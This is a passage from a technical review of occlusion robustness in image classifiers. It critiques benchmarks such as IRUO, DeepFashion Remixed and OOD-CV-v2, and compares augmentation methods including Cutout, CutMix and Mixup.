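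The same problem appeared in *PoseBench* (2026), which tested how well vision models represent an object's pose in real images, grouped by how much of the object's surface was visible. DeiT III, a transformer, declined very little as visibility fell, but scored only 0.53 to 0.57 at every level, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *PoseBench* calls this a floor effect, meaning that the scores were already too low to fall much further. Among the models whose scores had room to fall, DINOv2 declined least, and it scored much higher overall than DeiT III.

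A second problem with ViT-B's figure is that the model scored 67.4% on the smaller set's 184 unoccluded images but 80.0% on unoccluded objects in the full IRUO test set. No other model's scores on the two sets differ by more than five points, and sampling error in 184 images is too small to explain a 12.6-point gap. Kassaw and colleagues do not comment on it. On the full set, ViT-B falls to 65.9% at level 1 and 47.7% at level 2. This total drop of 32.3 points is almost the same as the 32.5 points that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 each lose. ViT-B's apparent resistance to occlusion therefore comes from its unexplained low score on the smaller set's unoccluded images.

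Swin-B with Mixup drops by 29.7 points in accuracy on the full set, only slightly less than the other models. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no model in their comparison has an advantage specific to occlusion, and that a model's accuracy on clear images largely predicts its rank on occluded ones. They add that this pattern is empirical and may not hold in general.

### Real and synthetic occluders

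Kassaw and colleagues tested whether synthetic occluders are a fair substitute for real ones. They covered parts of the objects in the unoccluded IRUO images with white boxes, black boxes, random noise, a zebra-print texture or objects cut out of COCO. They then ranked the 14 model versions by accuracy under each of these five conditions and under real occlusion.

They compared the six rankings with the Friedman test, which treats each type of occlusion as a judge. For *n* judges and *k* models, it computes

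*Q* = [12*n* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × Σ (*r̄*(*j*) − (*k* + 1)/2)²,

where *r̄*(*j*) is the average rank of model *j* and the sum runs over all models. If every judge ranked the models at random, the average ranks would all lie near the middle, here 7.5, and *Q* would be small. With six judges and 14 models it can reach at most 78, when all six agree completely. The results were 71.0 for light occlusion and 65.5 for heavy occlusion, so random ranking is out of the question. Kassaw and colleagues concluded that any of the tested occluders is suitable for measuring how occlusion affects accuracy.

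The test does not support such a broad conclusion. Five of the six judges are synthetic, and agreement among those five alone could produce a high *Q*. If all five ranked the models identically and the real photographs gave exactly the reverse order, *Q* would be 34.7. That is above the 22.4 needed to reject random ranking at the usual 5% level, even though synthetic occlusion would be completely misleading about real occlusion.

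It is better to compare the models' ranking under real occluders with their ranking under each synthetic kind. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For heavy occlusion, the correlations calculated from the published ranks are 0.95 for black boxes, 0.92 for white boxes, 0.86 for noise, 0.81 for pasted objects and 0.63 for the zebra print. Plain boxes therefore give roughly the right order. Pasted objects look more realistic but match the real order less well, and they would mislead someone choosing between good models. DeiT trained with CutMix ranks first with pasted objects but sixth with real occluders, while Swin without augmentation ranks sixth with pasted objects but second with real ones.

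However, agreement on rank does not show how large the loss is. The next table shows accuracy in per cent on the full test set.

| Model | No occlusion | Light, real | Light, black boxes | Heavy, real | Heavy, black boxes | Heavy, pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 65.9 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 35.4 |
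| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4 | 76.0 | 88.2 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.1 |

Swin scores 78.9% when black boxes hide more than half of the object and 59.7% when real objects do. A developer who tested it only with boxes would expect accuracy to fall by 10.5 points, but with real objects it falls by 29.7. No simple correction would help, because the error differs from model to model. For example, tests with pasted objects understate Swin's loss by 13 points and overstate ResNet-50's by more than five.

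Synthetic occluders also exaggerate the differences between models. Swin leads ResNet-50 by 10 points on unoccluded objects and by 13 under heavy real occlusion, but by 25 under black boxes and 32 under pasted objects. The huge advantage of transformers in PatchDrop, which blacks out squares of the image, is an extreme example. ViT-B is also a transformer, yet it comes eighth under light real occlusion and last under all five synthetic types. This drop and its inconsistent score on clear images suggest that something went wrong in some of its tests.

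Part of the difference between real and synthetic occlusion probably comes from other features of the images. Kassaw and colleagues pasted boxes onto clear views, so everything outside the box stayed as easy to see as before. An animal that is really half hidden in a video is often also far away, blurred or in a crowd. The human comparison left out blurred and small images, and on the remaining ones Swin scored 77.2% under heavy real occlusion, compared with 59.7% on the full set. Its score on unoccluded objects rose by less than five points, so its loss from heavy occlusion shrank from 29.7 points to 16.8. The smaller set also represents all classes equally, which may account for some of the change, but a good part of the loss on the full set seems to come from poor pictures. Real occluders, unlike pasted boxes, can also belong to one of the 23 classes.

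*Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* goes further and calls the common artificial occluders unsuitable for judging or promoting robustness to real occlusion. It compares 30 people with convolutional networks and transformers trained on clear images, images partly covered by geometric shapes, or images partly covered by objects cut out of photographs. Networks trained with the geometric shapes remained vulnerable to natural occluders. This conflicts less with the ranking result than it may seem to, because the IRUO networks had not trained on any occluders. Once a network has trained on images with grey boxes, a test with grey boxes measures its accuracy on a familiar occluder, and its rank may no longer reflect its accuracy on others.

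### Fences, grids and fine dots

Two experiments in IRUO concern diffuse occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues define diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluded. It is near zero for a large box, where almost every occluding pixel is surrounded by others, and high for scattered dots.

The first experiment compared solid grey boxes with grey grids and slanted lines that hid the same share of the object, in four bands from 10–30% to 70–90%. Swin came close to human accuracy with boxes in the higher bands, but fell well behind with grids and lines. In the highest band, it trailed people by about nine points more with grids and lines than with boxes. The second experiment covered a quarter, half or three quarters of the image with a regular pattern of squares 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. Swin trailed people most when the squares were 4 pixels wide or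 smaller, and hardly at all when they were 16 pixels wide.

Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the patches are responsible. Swin's are only 4 pixels wide, and larger squares are more likely to cover whole patches and leave others uncovered. Attention maps from ViT-B, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, fit this account. The model attended strongly to visible parts of the object when the squares were large, and much less when the squares were smaller than a patch.

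These experiments collected few human answers. Five new people took part in each, and each person labelled 50 images, giving 250 answers per experiment. The first experiment had three kinds of occluder and four bands, so there were about 21 answers for each combination. If people are right about 70% of the time, a score from 21 answers has a standard error of ten points, as large as the effect itself. The second experiment had five sizes and three levels, so there were about 17 answers for each combination. The finding is plausible because both experiments found an effect in the same direction, but the nine points are only a rough figure.

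CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, show the same sensitivity. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with plain grey in different patterns, from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5%. They averaged accuracy over all the steps and divided it by accuracy on the uncovered images, so a model that lost no accuracy would score 100%. One large transformer scored 78.9% with coarse patterns (a sliding edge, six broad bars or a ten-by-ten grid of squares) and 61.3% with fine patterns that imitated rain and snow. With about 80% of the image covered, its accuracy fell by 22 points with the bars and by 60 points with the rain pattern.

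In the same study, a convolutional CLIP model and a transformer of similar size both had 34.8% accuracy on uncovered images. Under the sliding edge, the convolutional model kept 72.2% of that accuracy and the transformer 74.8%. Under snow, they kept 38.2% and 60.0%. Fine occluders damage both designs but the convolutional one more, which agrees with what Kassaw and colleagues found on IRUO. Van Woerden and colleagues did not test people, so their results do not show how much of the loss was avoidable.

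In *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions* (2023), Lu varied the grain of the occluding pattern from large chunks to specks like ground pepper. Pretrained models did worst with patterns of medium grain and better at both extremes, and the human results followed a closely similar curve. This suggests that the difficulty lies at least partly in the pictures. A pattern of medium grain can cut an object into pieces too small to recognise and too far apart to join up.

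Lu's result and IRUO's are compatible if models lose more accuracy than people do on fine patterns and both do worst on medium ones, but neither study is large enough to settle this. A comparison between two models, without human volunteers, also suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. In *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw (2025) added a small component in front of a vision transformer to filter out diffuse occluders. The modified model classified diffusely occluded images more accurately than the original, which shows that the images still contained information the original had not used.

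Accuracy can depend on the colour of the occluder as well as its grain. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) tested models on images with horizontal lines that covered about a quarter of the image and blended in with either the object or the background. Older convolutional networks such as ResNet did much better with these camouflaged lines than with black ones, so much of the damage from black lines comes from their contrast with the picture and not from what they hide. Transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, did about equally well with both kinds of line. ConvNeXt was also about as robust as the transformers. IRUO's convolutional networks are all older designs, so the large advantage it found for transformers may be due as much to the age of those networks as to attention. King and colleagues report results only for models,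 not for people.

### Brief displays and models that beat people

Some newer experiments had the opposite result from the vehicle study. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 people and 24 models on ImageNet validation images covered with randomly placed circles, which left between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. The people and models sorted the images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and car. Several models were more accurate than people on the occluded images. Most of these models had learned from images paired with text, but one had learned from more than 100 million images without text.

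The viewing conditions explain at least part of this. Each picture stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds before a patterned image, called a mask, replaced it to cut short the brain's processing of the picture. *Beyond core object recognition* combined brain recordings with masking and found that recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones, plays a major role in recognising occluded objects. A mask therefore interferes with the process that people rely on to recognise these objects. Tousi and colleagues say that the time limit probably kept people from making full use of context. Their human scores are a fair measure of rapid recognition but a poor estimate of the accuracy attainable on these pictures. The models' scores are a better estimate of that, since they show that the pictures contained more information than people extracted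 in 200 milliseconds.

Observers with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Tousi and colleagues recorded which categories each observer confused. People mixed up dogs with bears and trucks with cars. Many models trained on images alone tended to answer "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, probably because the circular occluders resemble parts of those objects. Grids of black squares similarly misled ResNet-50 into answering "crossword puzzle". Models trained with text made more sensible mistakes, but even the two best matched human confusions only about half as well as people matched one another. Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a model to infer the hidden parts, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of the amount of training data. The success of the model trained on images alone suggests that the data may be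 enough.

Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, tested whether networks differ from people because they lack training on occluded objects. They showed 30 people 752 grey images from eight categories, most of them partly covered by one of nine kinds of black or white occluder, for 100 milliseconds followed by a mask. They then trained four copies of one convolutional network, three with different sets of occluders and one with none, and compared the networks with the people across the kinds of occluder. All three networks trained with occluders were more accurate than the one trained without them. Training with shapes taken from photographed objects also made a network's strengths and weaknesses more like those of people, while training with computer-generated shapes did not. Keeping the photographed objects'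 original textures increased the similarity further.

The most human-like of these networks still accounted for only half of the explainable variation in human accuracy. Coggan and Tong also note that their ranking of the networks by accuracy is unreliable, because some training occluders resembled the test occluders more than others did. In a related abstract, *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, Coggan and Tong (2024) found that networks trained without labels resembled people at least as closely as those trained with labels. These results bear on why people are robust, but they do not show how accurate a network could be, since a network might recognise hidden objects very well and still fail on different ones than people do.

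### Blocked objects in ImageNet

IRUO's images come from videos chosen for their occlusion, so they don't show how often occlusion matters in an ordinary test set. The most widely used one is the ImageNet validation set. Among its 50,000 images, the *ImageNet-X* annotations by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues mark 1,504 with a partial view, 219 with a blocking object and 105 with a blocking person. The last two groups together make up at most 0.65% of the set. A model could misclassify all of them and still reach 99.35% accuracy, so two models could differ enormously on blocked objects and have almost the same standard accuracy.

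The counts probably understate how much occlusion ImageNet contains, because annotators marked differences from typical images. If the typical photograph of an instrument shows hands around it, they would not mark the hands in another photograph. Heavy occlusion is certainly rare, though. Chandler and Mingolla (2016), in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this to the way people compose and select pictures. They built their own dataset because ImageNet had too few examples to measure the effect of occlusion.

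Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared about 2,200 models by error ratio, which is the error rate on images with a given peculiarity divided by the error rate on all images. A ratio of 2 means that errors are twice as common as usual. They assigned each image to its most prominent peculiarity, which reduced the groups to 80 images for object blocking and 60 for person blocking. Models trained on more data did somewhat better when a person was the occluder, and the best did nearly as well on those images as on all images. Objects blocked by other objects remained difficult for both convolutional networks and transformers. With only 80 images, an accuracy of about 67% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences between models are not meaningful.

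Nobody has measured human accuracy on these groups. ImageNet's labels are also less reliable for such images, and the error ratio counts every disagreement with them as the model's mistake, so it may overstate how much a better classifier could gain on blocked objects.

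## Occlusion as a controlled distribution shift: DeepFashion Remixed

The IRUO networks trained only on clear objects, so their lower scores on occluded objects reflect both missing evidence and distribution shift. DeepFashion Remixed, a collection of clothing photographs, can in principle separate the two, because its networks train on moderately occluded garments and are tested on both more and less occluded ones. ResNet-50 scores 26 points lower on the less occluded garments than on garments like those it trained with, whereas it would score higher on them if missing evidence were the only difficulty.

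*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepFashion Remixed as part of an effort to settle a disagreement about what makes vision models robust. Some researchers favoured data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), while others argued that only pretraining and higher standard accuracy help with natural shifts. Existing test sets could not be used to settle this because time, camera and place all changed at once. Hendrycks and colleagues examined four remedies: larger models, added self-attention layers, diverse data augmentation, and pretraining on larger and more varied collections. They used four new datasets: ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects), StreetView StoreFronts (shop fronts from different countries, years and cameras), Real Blurry Images and DeepFashion Remixed. No remedy helped on all the shifts they studied. Of the four datasets,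 only DeepFashion Remixed varies occlusion.

### Construction

The photographs come from *DeepFashion2* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 491,000 pictures from online shops and their customers, showing 801,000 garments of 13 kinds. Annotators marked a set of landmarks on each garment, 15 for a vest and 39 for a long-sleeved coat or jacket, and recorded which landmarks were hidden. Occlusion is slight if it affects fewer than 20% of the landmarks, heavy if it affects more than 50%, and medium in between. Hair, the wearer's body, accessories and other garments count as occluders. Parts of a garment outside the frame have a separate label, zoom-in, and don't count as occluded. Two further labels record the viewpoint and the scale, which is the share of the picture that the garment fills.

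Hendrycks and colleagues held all four attributes fixed in the 48,000 training images: medium occlusion, medium scale, a side or back view, and no zoom-in. One test set has the same attributes. Eight others each change one attribute, to slight or heavy occlusion, small or large scale, medium or large zoom-in, or one of two other viewpoints.

DeepFashion Remixed uses mean average precision (mAP) as its score because one picture may show several garments. If a jacket covers a top, both labels are correct, so recognising the jacket does not lower the network's score, whereas it can in a single-label test.

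The share of hidden landmarks is only loosely related to the share of hidden cloth. Landmarks lie on a garment's outline and where its parts join, so a bag held against the middle of a shirt may hide none of them, while long hair over the neckline may hide several. The heavy occlusion level also leaves out some of the worst cases, because Ge and colleagues had annotators discard pictures with large occlusions while cleaning the dataset.

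### Occlusion scores

The table gives mAP for the nine networks in the paper, and the losses calculated from it. All but the last are versions of ResNet-50. Pretraining used the full ImageNet collection. Random Erasing deletes rectangles from the training images, Style Transfer repaints the images in the style of artworks, AugMix blends several simple alterations, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network.

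| Network | No shift | Slight or no occlusion | Heavy occlusion | Loss, slight | Loss, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 36.4 |
| + pretraining | 80.8 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 25.6 | 37.8 |
| + self-attention | 77.4 | 52.1 | 40.9 | 25.3 | 36.5 |
| + Random Erasing | 78.9 | 52.5 | 42.6 | 26.4 | 36.3 |
| + speckle noise | 78.9 | 52.6 | 40.8 | 26.3 | 38.1 |
| + Style Transfer | 80.2 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
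| + DeepAugment | 79.7 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 27.1 | 36.9 |
| + AugMix | 80.4 | 55.3 | 42.8 | 25.1 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 52.3 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 38.0 |

No remedy changes the robustness gap by as much as two points. Random Erasing, the only one that imitates occlusion, raises the score under heavy occlusion by 1.4 points, but it also raises the unshifted score by 1.3. Style Transfer raises the score under heavy occlusion by more, 2.0 points, although it doesn't hide any part of the image, and it raises the unshifted score by at least as much. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that nothing substantially improved shifted scores on this dataset beyond what the unshifted scores explain.

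That holds for occlusion, but one of the other test sets appears to be an exception. On clothes that nobody is wearing, pretraining raised the score from 50.5 to 63.0, four times its gain without a shift. This gain may not be reliable. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the paper's authors, adds results for a second division of the same photographs, in which pretraining lowered the score on unworn clothes by 1.5 points. It also lowered the score on slightly occluded garments by 2.2 points, whereas in the first division it had raised that score by 3.7. The two versions used different base networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but the reversals suggest that differences of two or three points between methods mean little here.

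### Why a clearer view lowers the score

The networks trained only on garments partly hidden by arms, bags and hair, so they may rely on the parts that usually stay visible, or on the occluders themselves. For example, a jacket's edge is good evidence of a top underneath. A garment in full view would then lack some of these cues and show parts that the networks never learned to use.

Ge and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a network that draws a box around each garment and classifies it, on DeepFashion2 pictures with every level of every attribute, and its results were as expected. The next table lists its average precision, multiplied by 100, beside ResNet-50's mAP on DeepFashion Remixed. The two tasks differ, so only the order within each column is informative. An asterisk marks the level ResNet-50 was trained on.

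| Attribute | Level | ResNet-50, DeepFashion Remixed | Detector, DeepFashion2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | slight | 51.5 | 71.2 |
| | medium* | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| | heavy | 41.2 | 37.2 |
| Zoom-in | none* | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| | medium | 48.7 | 62.9 |
| | large | 73.3 | 46.6 |
| Scale | small | 39.4 | 60.4 |
| | medium* | 77.6 | 70.0 |
| | large | 73.0 | 66.0 |

The detector does best with slight occlusion. Clear views of clothing are therefore not inherently harder, and ResNet-50's drop in performance must come from its restricted training or the make-up of the test sets.

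The zoom-in scores suggest a problem with the test sets. ResNet-50 was trained on garments that lay wholly inside the frame, so a garment should be harder to recognize when more of it is cut off, both because it looks less familiar and because less of it is visible. Yet the model loses 29 points at medium zoom-in and only 4 at large. According to Basart, its training also included random crops, which gave it practice with cut-off garments and makes the 29-point loss even stranger. Either the columns are mislabeled or the sets differ in something besides zoom-in. If the second is true, the two occlusion sets may also differ in something besides occlusion.

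The mix of garments is the likeliest difference. Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures by four attributes and did not, in their description, balance the labels. Occlusion is bound to vary with the kind of garment, since a coat usually hides the top beneath it while little hides the coat. Average precision depends on how common a label is, even if the network recognises the garment equally well everywhere. Suppose that a share *p* of the pictures contain a skirt, and that at some threshold the network accepts a share *t* of the pictures with skirts and a share *f* of those without. Its precision is

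*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *t* stays at 0.8 and *f* at 0.1, precision falls from 77% to 47% when the share of pictures with skirts falls from 30% to 10%.

The averaging adds to the effect because, as Basart explains, the mAP for this dataset weights each kind of garment by its frequency, so a set dominated by one garment gets a score close to that garment's. If every picture had one label, a network that ordered the pictures at random would score about 8 with 13 equally common garments, but about 50 if one garment made up 70% of the pictures. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the label frequencies in the nine test sets, so nobody can calculate from the published figures how much of the 26 points those frequencies explain.

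The second version of the dataset partly tests whether the loss on clearer garments comes from unfamiliarity with clear views. For this version, Basart used all of the DeepFashion2 training pictures except those with the combinations of attributes reserved for testing. This suggests that the network trained on many slightly occluded garments, such as ones that were also small in the picture, but not on the exact combinations in the test. ResNet-101's score still fell from 78.7 without a shift to 53.7 with slight occlusion and 42.9 with heavy occlusion. The 25-point loss with slight occlusion was almost the same as before. If unfamiliarity with clear views had caused most of that loss, the broader training should have reduced it.

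Other properties of the photographs may vary along with occlusion. DeepFashion2 mixes shop pictures with customers' own, and shops have good reason to show a garment unobstructed. It also labels each garment separately, and a picture may contain up to seven. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how they assigned a single occlusion level to a picture of, for example, an unobstructed jacket over a half-hidden top. Their choice would affect the number of labels per picture, and therefore the mAP.

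### Unclear viewpoints and set sizes

The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about the viewpoint sets. According to the text, the training garments appear from the side or back, and the two viewpoint tests show frontal views and unworn clothes. In the results table, however, the two columns are headed "No Wear" and "Side/Back", which would imply training on frontal views. The thesis contains the same mismatch.

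Figures from Ge and colleagues suggest that the table is right. Only 15% of the 801,000 garments, about 120,000, appear from the side or back. Half of all garments have medium scale, and fewer than 70% have no zoom-in. If these attributes are independent, at most 42,000 side or back views meet both conditions, which is too few for 48,000 training images even before any selection for medium occlusion. Up to 219,000 front views would meet them, since 78% of garments are seen from the front. The training set was therefore probably frontal. However, the attributes may well be correlated, and the appendix's list of test sets matches the text rather than the table.

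Viewpoint matters for interpreting occlusion because the wearer's body counts as an occluder. In side views, the body hides the far half of a shirt, so many of the hidden landmarks would reflect self-occlusion. In frontal views, hidden landmarks more often result from something separate in front of the garment, such as a bag or a second layer of clothing.

The appendix names nine test sets but gives only eight sizes, in this order: 42,640, 7,440, 28,160, 10,360, 480, 11,040, 10,520 and 10,640. The names begin with the unshifted set, followed by slight and heavy occlusion. If the missing size is the unshifted set's, the slight set has 42,640 images and the heavy set 7,440. If it belongs to a set further down the list, they have 7,440 and 28,160. Either way, both sets are large enough that chance cannot explain a loss of 26 points. The score on the set with only 480 images is much less certain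 than the others, because that set would have about 37 images for each kind of garment if each image showed one garment, and fewer for rare garments.

### How much the dataset can establish

The comparison between remedies is more reliable than the size of the losses. All nine networks were tested on the same pictures, so an odd mix of labels affects them alike, and none of the remedies helped much with either occlusion set. The sets with slight and heavy occlusion each lie one step from the training images, but the 10-point difference between them measures the effect of the missing evidence only if a step in either direction is equally unfamiliar and the two sets contain similar garments. The zoom-in scores give little reason to expect that.

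The data also have only three levels of occlusion, too few to show where recognition begins to fail. A garment with 21% of its landmarks hidden is in the same level as one with 49% hidden.

There is no human score either, though one would be especially useful for clothing. Several of the 13 kinds differ only in sleeve length, with separate classes for short-sleeved and long-sleeved tops, outerwear and dresses. When a coat covers both arms of the top beneath it, a network or a person may be unable to tell from the visible part which kind of top it is. Some of the 36-point loss under heavy occlusion is probably unavoidable for this reason, but nobody has measured how much. Clothing also bends and folds, and is most often hidden by other clothes, so a loss measured on shirts may not carry over to cars or animals.

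### Occlusion beside other single shifts

A later series of datasets also changes one factor at a time, but for rigid objects. *OOD-CV* (2021) tests models on photographs in which an object's shape, texture, pose, surroundings or weather differs from those in the training images. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added an occlusion set, made by pasting animals, plants and people cut out of COCO photographs over 40% to 60% of the object and 20% to 40% of its background. The dataset has ten classes, such as aeroplane, bus, chair and sofa, with 8,532 training images, 3,887 ordinary test images and 5,779 occluded ones.

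The next table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent for each shift alone and in combination with an unfamiliar object shape or pose.

| Shift | Alone | With unfamiliar shape | With unfamiliar pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Weather | 71.5 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Texture | 67.6 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Surroundings | 65.1 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Occlusion | 58.5 | 36.7 | 40.1 |

Occlusion causes the largest loss of the six shifts, 25.4 points. (The paper's text gives 15.4, which does not match the scores it reports.) Unfamiliar surroundings cause the second largest, 18.8 points. The ranking depends on how strongly each shift was applied, and there is no common scale for comparing a half-covered car with a given amount of snow. Occlusion is also the only synthetic shift. Since the occluders cover some of the background too, part of the loss may come from missing context.

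The mix of classes changes here as well, but Zhao and colleagues publish the counts. Cars make up 8% of the ordinary test images and 31% of the occluded ones, while trains fall from 22% to 6%. Unlike average precision, accuracy on a single class does not depend on how common the class is, so the distortion should be smaller than in DeepFashion Remixed. Overall accuracy still shifts if cars are easier or harder to recognise than trains. Averaging the ten class accuracies with equal weight would remove this effect.

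The remedies worked no better here than they had on clothing. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.2 points on occluded objects and 0.6 points on ordinary images. PixMix, a related method, raised it by 1.3 and 1.4 points, and Style Transfer lowered both scores. Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin, a transformer, made little difference to robustness against any of the shifts. This agrees with what Kassaw and colleagues found for real occluders, but conflicts with the large advantage of transformers on images with blacked-out squares.

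Occlusion impairs locating objects more than naming them. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from an mAP of 40.6 on ordinary images to 10.0 on occluded ones. The classifiers had an easier task because Zhao and colleagues first cropped each picture to the object's known position.

Tests that change one attribute at a time can miss the extra loss that occurs when shifts combine. ResNet-50 loses 25.4 points under occlusion alone and 7.8 under an unfamiliar pose alone, a sum of 33.2, but it loses 43.8 when the two are combined. For occlusion and an unfamiliar shape, the combined loss is 47.2 points, against a sum of 40.6. One plausible reason is that a network can compensate for a hidden wheel when the rest of the car looks familiar, but has more difficulty when the car is also upside down. Outside the laboratory, occlusion often occurs with an odd angle or bad weather, so a single-attribute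 test probably understates the loss there.

*A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (2024) extends the design with Occluded-OOD-CV, a dataset that combines each of the five original shifts with four levels of occlusion, from none to 60–80% of the object. Researchers can therefore measure how accuracy falls as more of an object is hidden, and whether it falls faster in snow or in unfamiliar surroundings.

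## Training methods and network designs meant for occluded objects

Most of the remedies tested on clothing images and OOD-CV-v2 were general. Researchers have also developed methods specifically for occluded objects, each based on an explanation of why networks fail. If a network relies too heavily on a few distinctive parts, hiding those parts during training should help. If it fails because it adds the occluder's features to the object's, it needs a way to exclude them.

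A method helps with occlusion specifically only if it improves accuracy more on occluded objects than on unoccluded ones. This comparison is uninformative when accuracy on unoccluded objects is already near 100%, as in the vehicle tests below, because that accuracy can barely rise.

### Erasing parts of the training images

*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) describes a method that fills a rectangle in randomly chosen training images with random pixel values. For each chosen image, the method draws the rectangle's area *S* and height-to-width ratio *r* at random within set limits, which gives a height of √(*S* × *r*) and a width of √(*S*/*r*). It then picks a random position and draws again if the rectangle would extend beyond the image. A rectangle covering a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel image, with a ratio of 2, is about 100 pixels high and 50 wide.

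Cutout is nearly the same as Random Erasing. According to *Survey* (2021), a review of methods that delete or mix image regions, Cutout deletes a region from every image and the region may extend past the image's edge, whereas Random Erasing usually alters half of the images. Cutout normally fills the region with plain grey. Hide and Seek, a third variant, divides the image into a grid and replaces randomly chosen cells with the dataset's average colour, so its training images look much like those in the PatchDrop test.

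Training on occluded images can greatly improve accuracy when the test images have the same occluders. *Now You See Me* (Gunasekaran and Jaiman, 2023) trained a ResNet-101 to distinguish 177 types of car, using either clear photographs or photographs partly covered by a box. The next table gives its accuracy in per cent when the box in the test images was the same size as in training.

| Share of the image covered | Trained on clear cars | Trained on covered cars |
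|---|---|---|
| 13% | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| 23% | 62.9 | 81.9 |
| 33% | 45.7 | 72.9 |

On unoccluded cars, the network trained on unoccluded images scored 89.4%, and the networks trained with 13% and 23% covered scored 89.6% and 88.8%. The gain is therefore specific to occluded cars. It also carries over to larger boxes, since the network trained at 13% scored 70.6% at 33%. But training and testing used the same kind of box, so the network may have learned little more than to ignore it.

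Vehicles behind real occluders are a harder test. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropped vehicles out of COCO photographs and sorted them by how much of each was visible. VGG-16 trained on clear vehicles scored 78.8% when 40–60% of the vehicle was hidden and 63.0% when 60–80% was hidden. Training with Cutout, using grey squares 70 pixels wide, raised these scores to 87.5% and 75.3%. The scores for 60–80% come from only 73 photographs, compared with 306 for 40–60%. Accuracy on clear vehicles rose from 99.1% to 99.3%, which was too close to the maximum to show whether Cutout also makes the network better in general.

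This result counts against Kassaw and colleagues' decision to train their IRUO networks only on clear images. The convolutional networks might have done better if trained with Cutout.

When Coggan and Tong replaced the texture of photographed occluders with a uniform colour, training with them still raised accuracy, but by less. Unlike a grey square, which mostly removes evidence, a textured occluder trains the network to ignore misleading evidence.

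### CutMix and Mixup

CutMix fills the deleted region with a piece of another training photograph and changes the label to match. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MixPro*, write this kind of mixing as

*x̃* = *M* ⊙ *x*(1) + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*(2),

*ỹ* = *λy*(1) + (1 − *λ*)*y*(2).

Here *x*(1) and *x*(2) are the two images and *y*(1) and *y*(2) their labels. *M* is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which image each pixel comes from, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and *λ* is the share of ones in *M*.

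Suppose the program pastes a 112-by-112-pixel square from a photograph of a bus into a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a cat. The square covers a quarter of the picture, so *λ* is 0.75 and the new label is 75% cat and 25% bus. The training error is

−0.75 ln *p*(cat) − 0.25 ln *p*(bus),

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to a class. A network that answers 90% cat and 10% bus has an error of 0.65, while one that answers 75% and 25% has an error of 0.56, the lowest possible. CutMix thus rewards a network for reporting the occluder in proportion to its size. Random Erasing, by contrast, keeps the label at 100% cat and rewards the network for ignoring whatever covers the animal.

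CutMix bases the label only on area, so it stays at 25% bus even if the pasted square contains only road. The later TransMix instead sets the proportions by how much attention a vision transformer pays to each part. MixPro relies less on the attention map while the network is still poor at the task, and it mixes the images in blocks that line up with the transformer's patches, so that no patch contains both. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the small transformer DeiT-S scored 78.6% without any of these methods, 79.8% with CutMix, 80.7% with TransMix and 81.3% with MixPro. DeiT-S trained with MixPro also did best in PatchDrop at every level of masking. This is weak evidence of resistance to real occluders, because the network also improved on clear images and had trained on blocks aligned with its patches.

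Mixup is a good control for CutMix because it doesn't hide any part of either image. It averages two whole photographs, for example 75% of the pixel values from a photograph of a cat and 25% from one of a bus, and mixes the labels in the same proportions. The whole cat is still visible, as in a double exposure. If CutMix works by forcing a network to recognise objects from their parts, it should beat Mixup on occluded objects.

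Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned ResNeXt-50 (a convolutional network), DeiT and Swin with CutMix, with Mixup and with neither. On IRUO's photographs with heavy real occlusion, CutMix lowered the accuracy of all three models by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and Mixup changed it by −0.6 to +0.3. On images with pasted objects, CutMix raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Mixup raised it by a similar 0.5 to 3.3 points, although it does not hide any part of the image.

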